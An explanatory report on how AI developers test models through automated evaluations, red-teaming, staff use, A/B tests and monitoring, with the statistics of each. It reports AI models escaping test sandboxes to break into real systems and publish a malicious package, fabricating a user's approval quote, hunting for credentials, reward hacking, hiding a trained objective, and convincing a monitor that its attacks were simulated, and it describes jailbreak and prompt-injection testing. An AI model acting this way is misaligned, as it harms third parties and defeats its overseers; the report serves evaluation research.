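# Automated evaluations, human red-teaming and user testing of AI models: what each finds and what each misses

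## How are AI models tested before and after release?

Companies that develop large AI models test each new version before release and keep monitoring it afterward. In automated evaluations, software gives the model thousands of prepared inputs and scores its responses. Other tests rely on people, including specialists who try to make the model misbehave, employees who use it in their daily work, paid participants, and ordinary users who receive a new version as part of an experiment. Developers usually publish a report on the testing, called a system card, with each major release. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, covers biological and cyber risks, the automation of AI research, and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). It also includes findings from METR, an outside group of AI safety researchers.

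### Evaluations and graders

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI system an input and applies a fixed rule to score what the system does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, defines the parts of an eval. A task is a single test case with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of one test run or conversation, including any tool use. The grader is the code, model or person that scores the output. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the trial ends. For example, an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a database) may say at the end that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

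One of the guide's examples is a support agent that must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. The customer is usually a simulated user, a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. Four checks apply:

- A judge model, which is a language model in the role of grader, decides from the transcript whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the refund policy it had looked up.
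- Code inspects the records to see whether the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through.
- Code also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation.
- A counter fails any conversation longer than ten turns.

Suppose the agent apologises, explains the policy, verifies the customer, refunds 80 and closes the ticket in seven turns, but never sends the confirmation. This trial fails if the evaluation requires every grader to pass, but it may well pass if the evaluation adds up weighted scores and sets a threshold. The result therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model.

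Code, judge models and human experts can all grade a model's answers, and each has weaknesses. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader had marked down "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. A judge model can grade open-ended answers and tone, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to check them against human verdicts. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little evidence. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are too slow and expensive for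 most runs.

Models also vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, its chance of succeeding in all three of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The first figure matters more for a customer-service agent, which has to work every time, and the second for a programmer who can discard two bad attempts.

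### Six ways of testing a model

A battery is the full set of automated evaluations that a developer runs on each candidate model. It includes regression tests, which check whether a system still does what it did before a change. It can also include automated behavioral audits, in which one model probes another through many scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. What a battery measures depends heavily on where its inputs come from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a safety benchmark drawn from real conversations that the company's existing models had not yet handled well. Error rates on such a set are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

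Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a system fail or cause harm. Much of it consists of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and against adaptive attackers that change their strategy over several turns in response to the model's answers. In the adaptive test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every one of *n* attempts, which is hard even when few attempts work. The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which an attack works, and the two can differ widely. If 1% of attempts succeed, independently of one another, an attacker with 100 attempts per target will break about 63% of the targets. Developers also use attackers from outside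 the company. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic, for example, has sections on external red-teaming and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.

In staff testing, the developer's own employees use an unreleased model, in set checks or in their daily work. This is useful because real work is long and varied in ways that are hard to write into a task in advance. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of one model exposed failures its evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access and wrote new tests.

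In an interaction study, researchers recruit people, often paid contractors, to use a model under set conditions. The researchers choose the task and the model version, and they can measure how a conversation affected the participant as well as what the model wrote. A human grader, by contrast, scores an output without influencing it. Early-access programs resemble interaction studies but give the developer less control. For example, OpenAI collected feedback on real use from nearly 200 partners before releasing GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

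In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users of a live product to different versions and compares outcomes, such as ratings or how long people keep using the product. Because the assignment is random, the developer can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the version. The test requires many users and, according to Anthropic, takes days or weeks.

After release, developers monitor live use by tracking errors, complaints and samples of traffic, increasingly using other models to review them. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behavior on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Developers can add cases found through monitoring to their test battery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged.

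### One candidate's route to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company combines these methods to test a single update to ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. It is unusually specific about which results could stop a launch.

Testing starts with a snapshot, a version of the model saved during or after training. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training separately, then combines the promising ones in one model, which becomes the candidate. The candidate first goes through offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats these scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

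Internal experts at OpenAI also spend considerable time talking to the candidate model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. They look for behavior that the quantitative tests don't capture.

Safety evaluations come next in OpenAI's list. In 2025, the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how models answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It also evaluated hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It tested whether a model could enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, only if the model might be at the frontier of capability.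 Red-teamers inside and outside the company attacked only frontier models and risky new products.

If a candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI then weighed all the evidence and decided whether to launch the model. After the GPT-4o episode, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

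In 2025, OpenAI required models to pass tests before public release. By September 2026, according to the GPT-6 Astra card, it also required its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them, and it then restricted their deployment for an initial period.

The other addition is a simulation of deployment just before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removed identifying details and the older model's answer, and had the candidate model write a new one. They then searched the new answers for failures and estimated how common each type of failure would be after launch. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as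 15 or about 7.

The replay also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test and fail in use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of those from traditional test sets. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so red-teamers still have to look for the rarest failures, which may be the worst. The method also replaces only one answer in a conversation that a person had with an older model, so it can't show how the person would have reacted to the new model's answer.

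### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

Anthropic's January 2026 guide compares six methods for understanding how an agent performs. The table lists each method's main strength, its main weakness and the closest step in OpenAI's 2025 account.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Closest step at OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Can run on every change, at scale, with no effect on users | False confidence if the tasks do not match real use | Offline and safety evaluations |
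| Production monitoring | Shows real behavior at scale | Problems reach users first | Watching early usage after launch |
| A/B testing | Measures actual user outcomes and controls for other causes | Slow, with little sign of why a metric moved | Small A/B test |
| User feedback | Surfaces problems nobody anticipated | Sparse, self-selected and tilted toward severe problems | Thumbs ratings |
| Manual transcript review | Catches subtle faults that automated checks miss | Takes time and covers cases unevenly | Expert spot checks |
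| Systematic human studies | Best available judgment of subjective quality | Expensive and slow, and raters disagree | None |

The match is loose in places. OpenAI's experts converse with the model, whereas transcript reviewers read its past interactions with others. Anthropic red-teams its own models, but red-teaming is not among the six methods in its guide, probably because the guide is mainly for teams that build products on top of a model. Neither list includes an interaction study as defined above. The trained raters in Anthropic's last row grade outputs, and OpenAI's A/B test involves real users but produces only aggregate numbers about them.

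### Three conditions for catching a failure

Anthropic compares combining these methods to the "Swiss cheese model" of safety engineering, in which each layer has holes and the next layer stops what slips through. This is a sensible argument for using several methods, but it helps only if the holes are in different places, and it doesn't cover what happens after a layer catches something. The following sections sort the evidence using this report's own scheme of three conditions, all of which must hold for testing to stop a failure from reaching the public.

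1. **The test must provoke the failure.** A battery of short questions will not produce a fault that appears only after hours of work, and a model that recognises a test may never show the fault there.
2. **Someone or something must recognise it.** A grader that reads only the agent's closing message will pass the flight booking that never happened.
3. **The person who decides on release must act on it.** OpenAI's 2025 evaluations for hallucination and deception could produce and score a failure, but they were not mainly there to hold back a launch.

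The probabilities of success at each step multiply. If a test provokes a given failure 90% of the time, the grader recognises it 90% of the time, and managers act on half of the failures reported to them, the process stops about 40% of such failures. Adding test cases would raise that figure to 45% at most, because it improves only the first step.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which outside testing found a problem before release. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, ran benchmarks and had its own experts question the model by hand. On one benchmark of dangerous requests, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the time with OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same condition, so the drop was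 easy to recognise. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every request, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio could detect the drop only because OpenAI had supplied a version without the filters. With the full production safeguards in place, the system refused every request from the start, so a tester with access only to that system would have had no sign that the underlying model had changed.

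## What do automated evaluations catch that people miss?

Automated evaluations run many more tests than people can, so they catch failures too rare for a small group of people to encounter and changes in performance too small to notice in conversation. Running more tests doesn't help, though, when no test scenario provokes the failure or when the grader scores the wrong thing.

### Rare failures

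If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, *n* independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 50 employees each have four conversations with a model that fails once in 1,000, the chance that any of them sees a failure is only 18%. With 2,300 automated conversations, the chance is 90%.

Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions in its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's system card. By September it was running about 4,100 per model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure at three failure rates.

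| Sessions | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound on the rate if no session fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2,300 | over 99% | 90% | 21% | 0.13% |
| 4,100 | over 99% | 98% | 34% | 0.07% |

The last column shows how common a failure could be if nobody has seen it. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which *n* conversations would all be clean only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 200 clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

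One incident in the September card shows the kind of failure that testers find only by running many trials. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) that let the model send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that fetched files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation. The partner rated the breach as borderline, and Anthropic rated its severity as low. The earlier case had evidently gone unnoticed until that search, so even when thousands of trials provoke a rare failure, someone still has to search the results to find it.

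The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are completely. Anthropic's 4,100 sessions come from about 2,100 scenarios, about two per scenario. If a failure depends entirely on the scenario, the second session adds nothing, and the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure is 88% instead of 98%. More importantly, *p* is the failure rate on the inputs the tester chose, which can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use. A tester who guesses where a model is weak can raise *p* from one in a thousand to one in five, and then a handful of attempts is enough to find the failure.

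Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of audit sessions could characterize them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million sessions, a developer would need about three million sessions without that failure. Developers can get closer to such numbers by using software to review records of real use. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its internal traffic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user.

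### Small changes

A person who gives a model 30 tasks a day will see about nine failures if it succeeds 70% of the time, and about ten if it succeeds 67% of the time. Nobody could reliably notice the difference. Across a million tasks, however, the lower rate means 30,000 more failures. Drops of this size do happen. One change to a prompt lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

To detect a fall from 70% to 67%, an evaluator needs about 3,760 trials of each version. This figure assumes the conventional standards: a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula is

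*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33] / 0.03²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With only 200 trials per version, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a real three-point fall could not be reliably distinguished from chance.

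The evaluator needs far fewer trials if both versions get the same questions. With separate sets, one version may get easier questions by luck. Sharing a set removes that risk, and the questions that both versions pass or both fail cancel out, leaving only those on which they differ. Suppose that in every 100 questions, the new version fails 5 that the old one passed and passes 2 that the old one failed. The net loss is still three points, but the evaluator needs only about 600 questions. The saving depends on how closely the two versions agree. If their answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 43 questions in 100, and the evaluator would need 3,760 again.

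Large differences are much easier to detect. For example, detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 20 trials per version. Anthropic advises teams building a new agent to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. A more mature agent needs a larger or harder set because the remaining improvements are smaller.

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which should pass almost every time. Once a model reliably passes a capability evaluation, its tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite. A high pass rate also makes small drops easier to detect, because results vary less near 100%. Detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 420 trials per version, compared with 3,760 for a fall from 70% to 67%.

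Two rates are hardest to compare when both are very low. During training, Anthropic uses a judge model to look for rewarded cheating, in which a model gets answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials and earns credit for it. On one large family of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier Claude models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Distinguishing 0.06% from 0.12% takes about 39,000 episodes per model. No team of people could read that many for each release, but a judge model can, and training produces the episodes anyway.

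Developers sometimes have to choose which version of a model to release before they have enough data. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with and one without some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the run-to-run variation the company had seen before. It could have been chance, or a real difference that the test was too small to confirm. Employees also found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.

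### Inside an automated behavioral audit

The examples so far mostly involve counting passes and failures on fixed tasks. An automated behavioral audit uses the same volume of testing to explore behavior in a more open-ended way. The September card describes how Anthropic runs one.

Each session starts from a scenario description, taken from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100. Some describe attempts at misuse, and others give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, with high or low stakes. The list also includes routine requests from simulated users and open-ended situations meant to bring out surprising rather than harmful behavior. For example, a description might call for testing whether the model will delete other people's files when it runs low on disk space.

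An investigator model turns the description into a situation. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), play the user, and invent tools and their results. In the disk-space example, it might play an engineer who wants a stalled job running within the hour, on a machine where a colleague's results take up most of the space. If the target asks for permission before deleting anything, the investigator can rewind and try again with an engineer who is impatient or doesn't reply. It can also write the opening words of the target's answer and see how the target continues. One session may therefore contain dozens of conversations.

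The target is the model under test. In the main runs, it can use real tools on isolated computers, through either a graphical desktop or software for coding agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. These computers may hold copies of Anthropic's internal code, and a session may continue an employee's real one. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had already done something reckless or destructive, so the audit can check whether a new model repeats a failure seen in real use.

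Finally, a separate judge model reads the transcript and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperating with misuse or misleading the user. It scores every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. A model's average score on a dimension therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios could have triggered that behavior. Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models that went through the same scenarios.

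Comparing models on many dimensions makes false alarms more likely. If a developer compares two identical models on 40 dimensions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect about two apparent changes. A small change on one dimension is weak evidence of a real change until it recurs in a second run or a reader finds the cause in the transcripts.

Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept users' claims of authorization that it could not verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs it had not received, or falsely claim to have finished a task. These differences are modest, and a person who spent an afternoon with each model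 might well have missed most of them.

Evaluations may be biased when a company uses its own models to investigate and judge another of its models. Anthropic used to rely on a version of its previous top model with reduced safeguards, so that no model graded itself. In April it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the model under test, as investigators and judges. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports the same trends with either model and no sign that they favored themselves. This is reassuring about self-favoring, but it can't rule out a blind spot that both models share.

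### Searching 481 million transcripts

Software can also review finished tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past cybersecurity tests for similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the search had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in an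 environment run by Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Across the three incidents, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and 15 real systems installed it.

People had missed all of this. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have helped. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer who picked 200 transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of opening one of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, and each of the six runs contained at least ten hours of work by the model.

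To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to carry out the July search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company came across these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The agents could not have found this incident by judging transcripts more accurately, because they never examined the ones that contained it.

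Anthropic then searched far more widely. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from training, and from the subordinate agents that models launch. A filter scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The filter was crude, but it needed far less compute than Claude's review, so it could run on every transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

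The second search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the second search after it knew what the four incidents looked like, which made them easier to find. The result is good evidence that such incidents were uncommon in these records, but weaker evidence that there were exactly four.

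### Failures that no scenario provokes

Anthropic's alignment audits before the incidents gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. After the incidents it built one, had an automated investigator run it, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The figure was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

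The failure occurred in 82% of runs in this situation, so two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing it. The earlier audits missed it because they never created the situation, and running the existing scenarios ten times as often would have made little difference. Finding no failures in 4,100 sessions therefore supports an upper bound of 0.07% only for situations like those on the list, not for everything the model does.

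The 82% also needs some caution because the investigator was actively trying to bring out bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The models took severely harmful actions only when they believed that at least part of the situation was fake, as it was in this test. Evaluation awareness complicates the ordinary audits too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts.

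An automated tester may also be too weak to find a fault. Anthropic checks new training environments by having models try to exploit them. During the training of Mythos 5.1, people reviewing transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive shortcuts. Some, for example, opened on a login screen but supplied no password, which encouraged the model to guess one. The automated checks had passed these environments because the older, less capable models running them could not find some of the exploits. Anthropic had also not rechecked old environments after improving its procedure. It later audited every computer-use environment and found that about half either encouraged such exploits or left room for them.

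In this case, a few people noticed the problem and automation then measured it. Anthropic wrote a new evaluation in which models faced a login screen without credentials, and found that every production Claude model it tested searched for credentials in 100% of tasks. It has done the same with the July incidents. According to the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. Automated tests are very good at catching a failure when it recurs, but someone has to imagine the situation or come across it to catch the failure the first time.

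### Graders that score the wrong thing

Even when a test elicits the right behavior, the grader can score it wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic changed both the grading and the software around the model, so the gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. Either way, the original 42% was a poor measure of whether the model could do the work.

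Larger samples don't correct a systematic mistake in the grader, because it shifts every trial in the same direction. They only make the wrong score look more certain. With 3,760 trials, a score of 42% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, even if the correct score were 95%.

Comparisons between versions are somewhat safer, because a grader that is equally harsh on both may still rank them correctly. But a grader that requires every decimal place will be harsher on a new version that rounds its answers more often, and will report a decline in research ability when only the formatting has changed.

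Anthropic describes similar faults elsewhere. In Terminal-Bench, a test of technical command-line tasks, a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the grader checked only one location. On a flight-booking problem from another benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, and the grader failed it. The company recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that a correct answer can pass. It also advises treating a faulty task as the likelier explanation when a strong model fails every one of many trials. Both checks catch graders that are too strict, but graders that are too lenient are harder to notice because few people investigate a good score.

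Judge models can be too lenient, and results can depend on the choice of judge. *RAudit* (2026), a study of how models reason when challenged, graded a set of mostly older models with GPT-4o and then with the stronger GPT-5.2. Three of the five models changed category. The stronger judge moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, from the study's best category, "discerning", to "sycophantic". A developer that replaces its judge between releases may therefore see scores change even if the model is unchanged.

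Judge models sometimes decline to score a transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two judge models to rate the investigator's behavior in 893 audit transcripts. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them (14%), mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine, so the researchers could usually use its score instead. If Opus 5 had been the only judge, they would have lost data mainly on these dangerous topics, and an average over the remaining transcripts would not have shown the gap.

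The most worrying case is a judge that accepts the model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

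Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation, a claim based largely on statements in the models' reasoning. It withdrew the claim in September as too strong. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Automation found the transcripts within a day, but people needed several more weeks to work out what they meant.

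## When people and automated testers examine the same system, who finds more?

Automated testers usually do well when the goal is fixed and success is easy to check. But groups of people have broken systems that software could not, and a person reading the results sometimes notices a problem that an automated summary leaves out. The comparisons are rough because people and software rarely get the same targets, time and information. They also differ in what they measure. One tester can succeed more often than another without finding any new kind of failure, and a tester who finds more may cost much more.

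### Success at a set goal

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free platform where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Each challenge was a capture-the-flag exercise built around a language model, and the platform checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

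Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every attempt themselves. Both figures count all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, so persistence mattered a great deal.

Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 160 were fully automated and 187 were hybrids, in which the user also worked by hand. The fully automated cases succeeded 76.9% of the time and the hybrids 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution, but in their own data the combination did worse than automation alone. This doesn't refute their advice, because the hybrids may include more of the hard cases. People who get stuck are more likely to switch methods.

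A more serious problem is that users chose their own method. Few people will write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was more common on difficult challenges, which lowers its overall success rate. But anyone who writes a program has some technical skill and has decided to keep trying, whereas the manual group includes everyone who tried a few prompts and left. The median user made only 18 attempts in total. Comparing users within each challenge removes the effect of difficulty, and automation still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. But on several of these only one or two users had automated anything, and the comparison doesn't account for differences in skill and persistence.

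The way sessions were labeled manual or automated makes this problem worse. Crucible had no record of who was using a program, so the researchers inferred it from behavior. They counted a new session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, were labeled automated, and most of those with ten or fewer were labeled manual. A statistical classifier and two judge models were used to label the less obvious sessions, and one judge's vote was enough to label a session automated. The judges often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 flagging 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagging 881. Because the rules rely heavily on the number of requests, they partly separate persistent users from casual ones, and persistent users are more likely to succeed with any method.

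When people succeeded by hand, they were often faster. The median solving time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, though the quick manual solutions came mostly from easy challenges. By category, people were about 13 minutes faster on challenges that called for systematic search, and automation was about 12 minutes faster where the model was connected to another system. These category figures deserve little weight because the paper is inconsistent. Elsewhere, Mulla and colleagues say automation has the advantage in systematic search. They also report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session. Across all 868 automated sessions, that would be about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

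The comparison is fairer when people and software attack the same targets, as they did in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. The researchers compared fixed sets of known attacks with adaptive automated attackers, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

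The fixed sets gave badly misleading results. Most of the defenses' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks broke most of the defenses in over 90% of test cases. The gap was especially wide for GPT-5 Mini, on which a standard fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense. Automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no added defense and in 47% to 81% when it had one.

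The contest and the automated search had the same targets in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, a group can be very likely to succeed at least once even if each person usually fails. The search would probably also have succeeded in more scenarios with repeated runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

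The participants as a group easily beat the search, but the search did better than two of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The third succeeded in 75% of them, only about two scenarios more than the search. The participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its attacks. Attacker models have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they attack.

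The share of attempts that work is an even worse basis for comparison. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same thing, and both groups can lower the average. A program may also make hundreds of attempts while a person is writing one. In the contest, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with one defense in place, compared with 28.8% without it. The defense probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. The organizers paid a prize for the shortest working attack in each challenge, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations on an attack that already worked, and each one that worked counted as another success.

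### New kinds of failure

An automated search can break a system more often without revealing anything new about it. Nasr and colleagues informally reviewed the strategies their search had used and noticed none that was completely new. The search was good at finding a version of a known idea that worked on a particular target. This helps a developer learn whether a defense holds, but it won't add much to the list of things to test for.

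People have reported finding more new ways to break AI systems than automated testers have, though the evidence is thin. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was involved in the exercise, never released the results, so outsiders can't check how different the 139 were or whether software could have found them.

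Researchers can run a more controlled comparison by planting a problem in a model and asking testers to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on false claims about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The language model exploited these supposed biases to get higher scores, and further training taught it to hide this.

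Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret, and three found it. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of it, and the team without them failed, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). An outside red-teamer who can only chat with a model is in much the same position as the team that failed.

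Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, as it describes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent solved the puzzle 13% of the time. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

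Four human teams are too few to show whether people do better than the agents. Three of the four succeeded, compared with 42% for the agents, but the teams' result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had several people each, so a single agent isn't a natural match for them. But the agents may have looked better than they would on an unfamiliar puzzle, because Anthropic had used this one while developing them.

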